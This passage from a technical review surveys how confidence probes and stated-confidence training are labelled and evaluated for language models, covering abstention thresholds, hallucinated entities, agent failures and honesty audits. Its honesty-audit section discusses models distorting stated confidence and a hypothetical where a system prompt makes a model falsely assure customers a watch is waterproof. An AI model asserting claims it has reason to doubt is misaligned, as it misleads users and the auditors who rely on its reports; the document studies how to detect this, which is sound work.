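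Training can also raise values along this axis without making the model more likely to succeed. The researchers trained copies of the model to choose a particular word from a list, such as "grapefruit". That word then had the highest value among the options in 36% of trials, up from 21%. When they told these models to use the preferred word in the names in a program, the models wrote fewer comments, as they had under high-value steering. Using a preferred word doesn't make a program more likely to work, so a probe along this axis could show unwarranted higher confidence.

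Jiang and colleagues suggest that the confidence signals found in earlier work could be parts of this more general signal. They studied mainly one model, and they acknowledge that other ways of building the axis would be reasonable and that theirs may contain features of the invented game. Their proposal can be tested with the labels used in this field. If the axis is the common source, controlling for a model's position on it should remove most of the correlation among verbalized confidence, token probability and semantic entropy, and steering along it should change all three. So far the steering results cover only stated confidence and behaviour.

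## Labels for abstaining, warning and referring to a person

A model's wrong answers do harm mostly when someone trusts them. To prevent this, a system can decline a question before writing anything, attach a warning to a finished answer, or mark the doubtful claims in a long one. In each case it can also refer the matter to a person. What the probe can read differs between these decisions, and this largely determines which label suits each one.

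### Before the answer

Before the system answers a question, the most useful thing to know is how likely it is to answer correctly. The label for this is P(IK), and the probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. If the system always shows its greedy answer, the correctness of that answer can be the label instead, and it takes less compute to produce. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, used this label for questions and trained separate probes to judge whether finished statements were true. In their tests on eight Falcon and Mistral models, now several generations old, trained probes were the most reliable of five kinds of confidence estimate. They also found that a model's confidence often changed when they reworded the input without changing its meaning, so a system might attempt a question in one wording and decline it in another.

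The choice between answering and referring depends on costs as well as on the chance of success. If a referral costs c, a trusted wrong answer costs L, and the chance of a correct answer is p, then answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. The system should refer the question when

p < 1 − c/L

If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a referral to a person, the system should answer only when the probability that its answer is correct is at least 0.9. A calibrated P(IK) probe estimates this probability directly. A developer would need graded answers to convert a semantic entropy, such as 0.90 nats, into the same probability.

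Cross-model tests by Kadavath and colleagues suggested that a probe on the question may partly measure how hard the question is for language models in general. *FacLens* (2025), which also predicts false answers from the hidden states of questions, reports similar patterns in different models, so a predictor trained on one model can transfer to another. A probe that measures general difficulty can still help decide whether a model should attempt a question, as long as the same questions are hard for that model.

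### After the answer

Once the model has answered, the matching label is whether that particular answer is correct, since P(IK) would give the right and the wrong architect in the bridge example the same score. Waiting for the answer also helps when a developer has no access to hidden states. Kale asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and open models to rate their chances of being correct before and after answering. The later ratings were usually better calibrated and more predictive of correctness, but the gains were mostly modest.

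A system can use both probes, declining the hardest questions immediately and checking the answers to the rest. The developer then has to set the second threshold using answers to questions that passed the first check. These answers contain fewer errors than a general sample, and the remaining errors may be harder to detect.

Semantic entropy is the better training label when there are no reference answers, or when the incoming questions differ from any graded collection. However, the evidence for its advantage on unseen tasks comes from older models. It suits decisions made before the model answers, because it describes the question. But no threshold on its scores can reduce the error rate below a certain level.

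Although an entropy probe can be trained without graded answers, a developer who wants to keep errors below 5% still needs some to find the right threshold. Graded answers aren't needed for this when the system has a fixed capacity for referrals. For example, if a clinic's staff can review 50 answers a day, the system can send them the 50 with the highest entropy, because only the order of the scores matters.

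### Claims in a long answer

A biography might contain forty names, dates and places, four of them false. A label for the whole text would not show the reader which of them to check, and most long answers would get the same label.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, labelled individual names, dates, figures and citations, which they call entities. They had models write detailed answers to prompts from LongFact, a set of 2,280 factual requests, and from their own set, which was about ten times as large. Claude Sonnet 4 then copied the entities from each answer word for word and checked them with web search. The researchers counted an entity as false if Claude found it unsupported or couldn't find enough information. They gave each token in an entity that entity's label.

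Entity labels stay aligned with the text, so a system can flag an error as the model writes it. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) labels spans of tokens and points out that probes such as those of Han and colleagues (2025) give one score per claim, which can't be mapped onto tokens.

An entity's label can still cover too much text. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong, and a probe shouldn't have to give "born" a high risk score. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

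loss = (1 − ω) Σ wᵢ · CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σ CE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

CE is the logistic loss, y is the label and p is the probe's score. The left sum covers every token, with a weight w of 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere. The right sum covers entities and uses only the highest token score in each. ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so by the end the loss is low when at least one token in each false entity scores high and every token in each true entity scores low.

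The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. HealthBench contains medical questions, and neither it nor MATH was part of the training data. The LoRA column is for probes trained together with small additions to the model's weights. These additions improve detection, but the probe then no longer reads an unmodified model. The last column gives the share of errors that the linear probe caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of correct items.

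| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Errors caught by linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 | 65% |
| HealthBench | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 65% |
| TriviaQA | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 86% |
| MATH | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 69% |

In a biography with 36 true entities and 4 false ones, the linear probe would catch about 2.6 of the errors and raise 3.6 false alarms. More than half of its warnings would be mistaken, despite an AUROC of 0.867.

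The TriviaQA results are probably too favourable, because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five samples or in none. Short answers are also a poor substitute for long ones in training. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, however much training data they had. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short answers, compared with probes trained on short ones.

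Semantic entropy probably does badly on long answers because of how the researchers had to measure it. They cut the text off just before an entity, sampled ten continuations and compared their meanings. But a biography could continue truthfully in several ways after "She later moved to", so the continuations can differ in meaning and still all be true, as with questions that have several correct answers. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* reports that output probability and entropy alone don't reliably beat guessing on long answers.

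Later results for probes are mixed. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes for Qwen2.5 7B on annotated answers to the LongFact prompts, and the probes clearly outperformed measures based on next-token probabilities. But in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), linear probes on hidden states had AUROCs of 0.543 to 0.574, compared with 0.770 to 0.833 for a method that doesn't read hidden states. Differences in scoring may explain part of the conflict. The 2026 paper scored each token separately, which penalises a probe that responds only to the final digits of a false date. Obeso and colleagues used the highest score in the entity, which gives such a probe full credit.

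### Errors in the claim labels

To check Claude's labels, Obeso and colleagues had a human annotator review a sample of 50, and the annotator agreed with 84% of them. They also planted 904 errors in rephrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities it marked. Using Claude Opus 4 instead of Claude Sonnet 4 to annotate the test answers changed the probes' AUROC by about 0.01, but the two models are related and may make the same mistakes.

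Claude missed planted errors only because it hadn't marked them as entities. In training, these errors are labeled "not false", like ordinary background text. In testing, they are left out because the researchers scored only the entities Claude had marked. The 65% in the table is therefore a share of the marked errors, and the share of all planted errors could be lower.

False flags are a greater problem. Suppose one in five entities is false and Claude's error rates are the same as in the test with planted errors. About 44% of the entities labelled false would then be true, and a detector that perfectly separated true entities from false ones, using no other information, would have an AUROC of only 0.78 on these labels. If two in five were false, it would score 0.89. The probes' scores of 0.85 and above on long answers could mean that false entities were common, that the labels were more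 accurate than the test suggests, or that the probes had learned what Claude tends to flag. Claude was told to be sceptical of obscure claims and to mark them as lacking information if it couldn't confirm them, so a probe could score well partly by detecting obscurity.

Some errors also don't fit the label, because a sentence can be false even if every name in it is real. In such cases Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase, such as a claim that one senator's opposition had blocked ratification in the US Senate. The probe is then trained to treat real names as part of a false entity.

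The resulting probes also work on text written by other models. When Obeso and colleagues applied LoRA probes to such text, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the probed model's own text. The probes therefore don't measure only the confidence of the model that wrote the text, and researchers can use a probe on an open model to check a proprietary model's answers.

### Thresholds for a new domain

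Obeso and colleagues also used their probes to stop answers midway. On SimpleQA, the system replaced an answer with an abstention as soon as any token's score exceeded 0.5. Per 1,000 questions, this reduced Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers from about 549 to 95, but it also reduced its right answers from 212 to 96. A threshold of 0.5 doesn't correspond to any particular error rate, since about half of Llama's remaining answers were wrong, compared with 89% of Qwen2.5 7B's.

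AUROC can't supply the threshold either, since it depends only on the order of the scores. A developer has to set the threshold on held-out questions from the domain where the system will be used. The model answers the questions, someone grades the answers, and the developer picks the loosest threshold at which the error rate among the answers shown stays within the target, as Phillips and colleagues did.

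The held-out set needs to be fairly large. If 200 answers fall below the threshold and 10 are wrong, the error rate is 5% with a standard error of about 1.5 points. Even with no errors, it takes 59 answers to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. Choosing the loosest threshold that meets the target also favours thresholds whose error rates on this set were low by chance, so the developer should check the chosen threshold on new questions.

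Suppose a pharmacy service wants at most 5% of its answers to be wrong. Its model answers 90% of questions about common drugs correctly and 40% of questions about rare ones. A probe rates each answer as low or high risk, and the service shows only the low-risk answers. For both kinds of drug, the probe rates 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones as low risk. The held-out set has 800 questions about common drugs and 200 about rare ones. Later, the service opens to hospital specialists, and 80% of its questions are now about rare drugs.

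| | Held-out questions | Later questions |
|---|---|---|
| Common and rare drugs | 800 and 200 | 200 and 800 |
| Right and wrong answers | 800 and 200 | 500 and 500 |
| Right answers shown | 640 | 400 |
| Wrong answers shown | 20 | 50 |
| Error rate among answers shown | 3.0% | 11.1% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The probe ranks answers exactly as well as before, but the service is now at more than twice its target. The original 3.0% was an average of 1.4% for common drugs and 15.8% for rare ones, so scoring the two groups separately on the held-out set would have revealed the danger.

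If only the proportion of wrong answers has changed, the developer can correct the estimated risk with a small graded sample of the new questions:

new odds of error = old odds of error × (new overall odds / old overall odds)

Among low-risk answers, the old odds of a wrong answer were 20 to 640, or 1/32. The overall odds rose from 1/4 to 1, a factor of 4, so the new odds among low-risk answers are 4/32, which is the 11.1% probability in the table. The correction fails if the probe works less well on the new questions. The developer then needs a new held-out set and possibly a new probe.

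Calibration results from research papers may not carry over to a real service, because the share of wrong answers may differ. Kale, for example, selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the data. A probe calibrated on this mixture would tend to overestimate the risk of error in a service where the model is right 95% of the time.

Referrals can help keep the threshold up to date. If the model also answers the questions it passes to a person, the person's answer can serve as a reference for grading the model's answer. These grades cover only high-risk cases, so someone still has to grade a random sample of the answers the system shows.

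### Agents and other multi-step tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Developers can usually grade only the result, for example by running tests on the finished program. If they train a probe on hidden states from every step, the only label for each state is whether the whole run succeeded, so sound early steps count as failures if the run fails later.

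*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated attempts at the same tasks by the same agents. In one example, an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over these twenty attempts, although it can't separate failed from successful attempts at the same task. Across the collections studied, more than 99.93% of the comparisons used to compute the AUROC were between different tasks or agents, and a predictor of this kind reached an AUROC of up to 0.945.

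Among attempts by the same agent at the same task, predictors that monitored the early part of a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Early signals from hidden-state probes were also weak. Stopping runs early became worthwhile only at an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. With a fixed budget, choosing which tasks to give computation to worked better than only stopping runs that looked likely to fail.

These results show the same difference between P(IK) and correctness in agents. The success rate on a task helps in deciding whether to attempt it or give it to a person, and a high AUROC across tasks is good evidence for that use. Deciding whether to interrupt a run requires information about that run. The signal was weak early in the runs and became stronger later. Some of the early weakness is unavoidable, because attempts at the same task start from the same prompt and have had little time to diverge.

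Labels for individual steps could be more specific, but researchers define a bad step in different ways. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) counts a step as an error if it changes something, is wrong on the evidence available at the time, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. A later step can offset the error. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) looks for the first critical error that the agent doesn't correct, and uses it to separate sound early stretches of a run from those already heading for failure.

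Suppose an agent booking a trip enters the wrong date at step 5, corrects it at step 9 and completes the booking. Step 5 is an error if each step is labeled on its own, but the run has no uncorrected error and succeeds. Labeling each step suits a system that asks for confirmation before every action, while the first uncorrected error is a better guide to when a person should take over.

Both labels take a lot of work to collect. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that developers can often collect outcomes automatically but need experts to find the decisive error. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) adds that labels for that error are ambiguous, because annotators would need to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

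We still have little evidence on how well confidence probes trained on step labels work in agents. The closest results come from written reasoning. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 4.5 to give two labels to each sentence in long chains of reasoning by three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. One label recorded whether the sentence introduced an error or an unsupported claim, and the other whether the reasoning up to that point had gone wrong overall. Linear and other small probes can be trained on either label, and the paper's probes for the sentence label had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.93.

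With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B caught about a third of the errors in the first third of the reasoning and over 80% of those in the last third. Errors were rarer early on, so a single threshold didn't suit the whole chain. A system meant to intervene early would need a lower threshold for the opening steps, which would raise more false alarms.

The researchers also used the correctness of the final answer to guide the annotation, so the sentence labels may partly reflect the outcome. They then removed chains with changes they considered illogical, such as a sudden leap to the right conclusion. This may have removed some genuine recoveries, where step labels differ most from an outcome label.

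## Labels for judging honesty and for training models to state their confidence

Judging a model's honesty requires knowing what it believed when it wrote an answer, which a system that only has to catch errors can ignore. A model that states 90% confidence is honest if it is about that sure, and one way to check is to compare the stated figure with a confidence probe's score. A large gap counts as a false claim of confidence. This check treats the probe's score as a measure of the model's belief, so the result depends on the label used to train the probe.

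### One statement and several verdicts

Suppose an auditor calls a stated confidence overstated if it exceeds the probe's score by more than 0.2, and each probe predicts its label exactly. The table gives the verdicts on the model's "90%" for architect A in two versions of the bridge example, where the right answer is B. Six of ten sampled answers name A in the original version, and all ten do in the other, as might happen if the model had learned a popular misconception.

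| Probe's label | Score if six samples name A | Verdict | Score if all ten name A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0 | Overstated | 0 | Overstated |
| P(IK) | 0.3 | Overstated | 0 | Overstated |
| Agreement among samples | 0.6 | Overstated | 1 | Not overstated |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.9 | Not overstated | 0.9 | Not overstated |

Agreement stands in for semantic entropy here, because an entropy in nats can't be compared directly with a percentage.

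With a correctness label, an honest mistake looks like a false claim of confidence, even when all ten samples name A. An unfounded claim can also pass as honest. In the original version, the model names B in three of ten samples, and if it adds "90%" to one of those answers, the correctness score is 1 and the claim passes.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses a correctness probe to audit a model that forecasts events. On 3,020 generated forecasts, the probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Stated probabilities above 0.5 were too high. The paper concludes that the probe recovers a well-calibrated confidence that the model distorts when stating it. But a probe fitted to graded outcomes can be well calibrated even if the model has no better estimate than the one it states. The result shows that the stated probabilities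 could be improved, which is a weaker claim than the title's.

A probe trained on verbalized confidence only compares the model's report with itself, so a model that output "90%" for every question would always pass as honest. A measurement taken inside the model has the same problem if it is built from the report. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) subtracts the raw scores of words that express low confidence from those of words that express high confidence, just before the model writes its rating. Changes in this difference correlated with changes in the stated rating at 0.815 in Qwen2.5 3B and 0.734 in Llama 3.2 3B. The paper rightly describes the difference as a proxy for verbalized confidence, not for the model's uncertainty.

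The label's one limited use in an audit is to test whether a prompt changes the model's stated confidence. An auditor could collect ratings of the same answers under a neutral prompt and under one that encourages the model to sound sure. A gap would show that the second prompt changed the ratings, but not which ratings were sincere.

Token probability, sequence likelihood and semantic entropy measure a model's confidence only if its output distribution reflects its beliefs. Suppose a system prompt tells a model to sell a watch and to assure customers that it is waterproof. All ten samples say the watch is waterproof, so the entropy is zero and a stated confidence of 90% passes the audit, whatever the hidden states contain about the watch. More sampling can't expose the lie, because the instruction affects every sample. When a question has several correct answers, the auditor can make the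 opposite error and flag justified confidence as overstated. For the model that picked at random among six prizewinners, agreement between samples is about 0.17, so a stated 90% would look too high.

Another option is to treat the mismatch as a warning without deciding which measure counts as the model's belief. Ji, Yu and colleagues, in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that a single linear feature governs how uncertain a model's wording sounds, and that it correlates only moderately with how much the model's answers vary in meaning. They use the mismatch between the two to predict false answers, which requires no claim about honesty.

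### Ratings and output probabilities in 30 models

If auditors treated the output distribution as the model's belief, they would find that stated confidence fails to match it almost everywhere. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, before and after instruction tuning. Its eight tasks with fixed options range from judging grammar to answering MMLU exam questions, with the larger sets cut to 200 questions. Each model gives an answer and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The paper compares this rating with the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled to sum to 1 across the options. For two tasks with open answers, it uses semantic entropy from five samples instead.

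They measured whether the rating and the probability rose and fell together, how far apart the two were on a common scale, and how well the ratings matched accuracy. The table gives the main correlations for the eight tasks with fixed options.

| Quantities compared | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Averages for each combination of task, model and prompt | 0.48 |
| The same averages, base models only | 0.26 |
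| The same averages, instruction-tuned models only | −0.005 |
| Individual answers, averaged over the combinations | 0.135 |

The 0.48 correlation comes largely from a difference between instruction-tuned and base models. The tuned models had higher ratings and higher token probabilities, which produces a correlation when the two groups are pooled. An auditor judging one statement needs to know how ratings and token probabilities are related across individual answers, and that correlation, 0.135, is very weak. Noise in the ratings explains only a little of this weakness. If the ratings were as repeatable as Gemma's, correcting for noise would raise the correlation to about 0.17. Bunching probably matters more, because many ratings were near the top of the scale and the tuned models' token probabilities were often close to 1. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 in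 four larger models, so the average may not apply to those.

The ratings were less well calibrated in instruction-tuned models, with a calibration error of 0.287, than in base models, with 0.191. The correlation for individual answers was 0.172 in tuned models and 0.118 in base models, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also report a closer relationship on easier tasks, but this trend was not statistically reliable across all eight tasks (p = 0.49). It was reliable only when they left out one task about humorous misspellings of names.

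Criticism, approval and even irrelevant remarks in the prompt also raised the ratings and weakened their relationship with token probability, so the same model could fail more audits after a compliment. Asking the model to reflect the probabilities in its final layer didn't significantly help. Zhang and colleagues describe their study as a comparison of two imperfect channels, and don't treat token probability as the model's true uncertainty.

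Confidence ratings can be useful even when they are only weakly related to correctness. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, the researchers sampled 16 answers per question and took a vote. Accuracy was 73.1% when all votes counted equally and 78.3% when each vote was weighted by its confidence rating. The equal vote used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so the difference in prompts could explain part of the gain.

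### When an internal state counts as a belief

Judging whether a model is honest requires some reason to think that the probe has found a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for this, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look inside the model because the usual ways of eliciting beliefs don't work on it. A person who can win money from a bet has a reason to reveal what they think, but a model can't collect the winnings and may not care about them.

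They define a belief as an internal mark that tags a statement as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that the model uses to decide what to write. One such statement is "Architect A designed the bridge." P(IK) and semantic entropy each have one value for the whole question, so a probe trained on either can't show which architect the model believes designed the bridge. At most, it could reveal a belief the model has about itself, namely that it knows who designed the bridge.

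Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true, or to do well on a measure such as the Brier score, on questions the model ought to be able to answer, because true beliefs should help explain the model's success. Correctness labels suit this standard if the training questions are also ones the model should know. On hard trivia, the model may believe many of the wrong answers, and training on correctness labels leads the probe to give them low scores. Truth and belief should mostly coincide on settled facts. A probe trained on such facts might later give a high score to a misconception the model holds, which would be a fault in an error detector but the right result in an honesty audit.

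But high accuracy isn't enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein retested the kind of probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on true and false statements. The original statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently learned a feature that coincided with truth only in the original data. Other features that coincide with truth are harder to remove, since nearly every statement in a usable test set is also easy to verify online or widely accepted.

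Coherence requires a statement to keep its probability when it is reworded, and the probabilities of the statement and its negation to add up to 1. The shares of sampled answers meet part of this standard automatically, since 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 add up to 1. But the model might not say "no" 40% of the time when asked whether A designed the bridge. Verbalized confidence might not add up to 1 even across the three architects, since the model could rate A at 90% and B at 40% in separate conversations. Kim and Kang's ratings also changed with the form of the same correct answer. A correctness probe that scores individual statements can at least be tested for coherence, although its training doesn't ensure it.

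Researchers can also train a probe to be coherent without knowing which statements are true. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this method was also fragile. They argue that too many other features are coherent, such as whether most Westerners believe a statement.

Uniformity requires the same way of reading beliefs to work across subjects. Correctness probes have a mixed record. Those trained on trivia performed close to chance on grade-school mathematics. Entropy probes transferred better in the older models tested in 2024, but they don't measure belief in a statement. As further evidence against a uniform representation, Herrmann and Levinstein cite a study in which the direction that separated true from false statements about cities changed when the statements were negated. They regard the standard as partly practical, because without it an auditor couldn't trust the probe in new domains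 where nobody knows the answers, which is where reading beliefs would be most valuable.

The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation in a way appropriate to a belief. In their example, a model must choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to take out in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it choose the newspaper, that is evidence of use.

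Verbalized confidence and commitment are the most promising labels here, because steering Gemma's hidden states changed both its ratings and its decisions to abstain. But an effect on the rating shows only that the state influences the confidence the model reports. A belief that A designed the bridge should also affect other choices, such as whose archive the model searches for the drawings. Token probability meets the standard only trivially, since it is the output that a belief is supposed to help produce. A correctness probe may read a state that doesn't affect behaviour. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which decodes whether a model is working from corrupted input, stresses that successfully reading a state doesn't mean it can be used to predict behaviour.

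Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no representation that meets these standards well. If so, a mismatch between a model's statement and a probe's output would be only a disagreement between two measurements, and an auditor would have no grounds for calling the statement dishonest.

### What each training target teaches

Developers may care less about the model's belief than about whether users can rely on the percentage it states. They can correct that percentage as the model writes, as Miao and Ungar did by steering, or train the model to state a better one. Training needs a target, and choosing one is much like choosing a probe's label. The table shows what the model would learn to say about architect A under different targets.

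| Target | Six of ten samples name A | All ten samples name A |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the answer | Low | Low |
| Share of correct samples | About 30% | Near 0% |
| Agreement among samples | 60% | 100% |
| Score of a correctness probe | Whatever the probe returns | Low only if the hidden states reveal the error |

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained models on the correctness of the answer they had just given. The model writes an answer and then a percentage. For each possible percentage i, the method takes the probability qᵢ that the model gives to it and computes

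loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If answers like this one are correct with probability η, stating a confidence r has an expected loss of

(r − η)² + η(1 − η)

The second term doesn't depend on the stated percentage, so the model does best by putting all its probability on the percentage closest to η. If η is 0.3, the average loss is 0.57 for saying "90%" and 0.21 for saying "30%".

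The form of the loss matters as much as the target. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the target text. If the texts are "0%" and "100%" and η is 0.3, the loss is lowest when the model gives "100%" a probability of 0.3. The model would then output "100%" in three samples out of ten, or always "0%" under greedy decoding, but never "30%".

Li and colleagues trained on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, and tested on it and four other question sets. The average calibration error fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral 8B. For Qwen2.5 7B it fell only from 0.378 to 0.287, and was still 0.421 on HotpotQA. These gains are substantial, but they don't show that the model now reports an internal state. It may have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, like the outside forecaster discussed earlier.

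### A failed experiment and its rescue

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, preregistered a plan to train Gemma 3 4B on ten sampled answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. The target confidence depended on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. This makes it a form of P(IK) rather than a measure of agreement, despite the reference to self-consistency in the title. A model that named the same wrong architect in all ten answers would therefore be trained to state 5% confidence.

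To avoid training the model on wrong answers, the plan included a filter that kept a question only if the most common sampled answer was correct. This would have excluded the bridge question. The filter left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high targets, so the model had almost no examples of when to state low confidence. On new questions, the AUROC of its ratings fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. The result was negative under the registered rules.

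Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the improvement must have come from the targets. However, this version wasn't in the registered plan, and it used one model and one training run.

The rescued model almost always said either "5%" or "95%". Its answers were right 22.3% of the time in the first case and 77.1% in the second, which implies a calibration error of about 0.18. One would expect this from ordinary fine-tuning when 85% of the targets are at one extreme or the other. Accuracy on trivia fell again, from 57.2% to 49.7%. Training on wrong answers can't fully explain the drop, because accuracy had fallen by about as much with the filter in place.

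Cacioli describes the result as compressing a signal with an AUROC of 0.999 into a single rating, with a loss of about 22.5%. Computing that signal means counting correct samples, which requires the reference answers, so 0.999 isn't a useful ceiling. The linear probe in the same study is a better comparison. It reached 0.837 on the original model's hidden states, and the trained ratings still ranked answers less well.

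### Five targets compared

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen3 8B on different targets for the same 2,700 mathematics questions, using one correct and one incorrect response to each question. The table gives averages over eight sets of mathematics problems.

| Target | AUROC | Brier score |
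|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples that were correct | 0.735 | 0.192 |
| Token probability | 0.747 | 0.242 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.577 | 0.394 |
| Grade from a language model | 0.711 | 0.323 |
| Half share correct, half correctness | 0.797 | 0.177 |

The low score for agreement is weak evidence against that target, because this version was trained only on correct responses and for half as many steps. It also grouped responses by a strict measure of textual similarity, so two solutions with the same answer could be put in different groups.

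The mixed target did best. For a question the model gets right 30% of the time, the target assigns 0.65 to a correct response and 0.15 to a wrong one. The average is still 0.30, but the model also learns to distinguish correct responses from wrong ones. If it could do so perfectly, this target would make it underconfident, because it would state 65% confidence in answers it could identify as correct.

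Reinforcement learning can also use correctness. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model with a logarithmic scoring rule that penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence. However, the model learns only from ratings it produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that, in three models, fewer than 5% of ratings were below 0.5 before such training. In their analysis, the strength with which training pushes a model towards a rating is proportional to the probability the model already assigns to that rating, so a model that outputs "30%" once in a thousand attempts will be very slow to learn to output it.

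They therefore fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on their mixed target, with examples spread evenly over the scale, before applying the *Rewarding Doubt* method. On eight datasets unlike the training data, this added step lowered the method's calibration error from 0.240 to 0.189 and raised its AUROC from 0.699 to 0.739. Fine-tuning alone improved calibration on these datasets but reduced AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, so a model can learn to state lower, more realistic percentages while getting worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

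### Probe scores as targets

*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), a follow-up to the Gemma study, trains the model to state its confidence using a linear probe's scores as targets. The probe uses the model's hidden states to estimate the chance that its answer is right. The scores are continuous, so the targets include intermediate percentages as well as extremes, and they contain only information that was available inside the model. However, the model also learns the probe's mistakes. For example, if the probe has learned that questions about bridges are easy, the model will learn to state high confidence when answering them.

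The study covers eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, their average confidence ratings were about 95% to 99%, while probes separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 in all but one model. After training, the ratings of models with up to 32 billion parameters recovered 91% to 115% of the probes' performance. Values above 100% mean that the ratings ranked answers better than the probes that supplied the training targets. At 70 billion parameters, a two-stage version of the training closed 66% of the gap, but only when the researchers read the probabilities of the confidence tokens instead of the stated figure.

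The paper attributes the original failure to routing, meaning that the model had information about correctness but it did not reach the position where the model writes its rating. Transplanting hidden states at that position transferred about 90% of the effect in either direction, while transplanting them in the middle of the question had no effect. This is good evidence about where the change acts, but it doesn't show that the original model had a belief it was failing to report, because training could also have taught the model to turn a cue about difficulty into a percentage.

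### Checking the probe after training

After a model is trained to state a probe's scores as its confidence, that probe is no longer an independent check on the model. Suppose the probe gives 0.8 to every question about bridges, and the model answers 40% of them correctly. After training, the model will output "80%" for these questions. Its stated confidence will match the probe's scores, so an audit based on the probe will find no overstatement.

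The probe may also misread the model after training, because its weights were fit to the earlier hidden states and changing the model's layers changes those states. To avoid this, *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026), which uses probes to decide when to correct a confident answer, alters only the layers after the probe. Most fine-tuning has no such restriction. The risk of misreading is greater if training rewards agreement with the probe's current score, since training can then increase agreement by changing the model's hidden states instead of its statements.

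Training a model to state its confidence can also change its answers, as the fall in Gemma's accuracy shows. The old correctness labels are then for answers the model no longer gives. Training can also change how the model reasons. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), which trained on the share of correct samples, found that 20% of generated answers included some checking of the model's own work after training, up from under 1.5% before.

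To check the model again after training, the developer collects its answers and confidence ratings on new questions that neither the model nor the probe was trained on. The developer then grades the answers and tests both the ratings and the old probe against the grades. Fitting a new probe shows whether the hidden states contain information that the ratings still miss. The new probe may work best at a different position from the old one, because *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports that fine-tuning increased the information about answer uncertainty in the hidden states where the model reports its confidence. An honesty audit needs more than new grades, because grades alone would again make an honest mistake look like a false claim. The auditor would also have to test whether the state that the new probe reads affects the model's behavior beyond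 the percentage it states.
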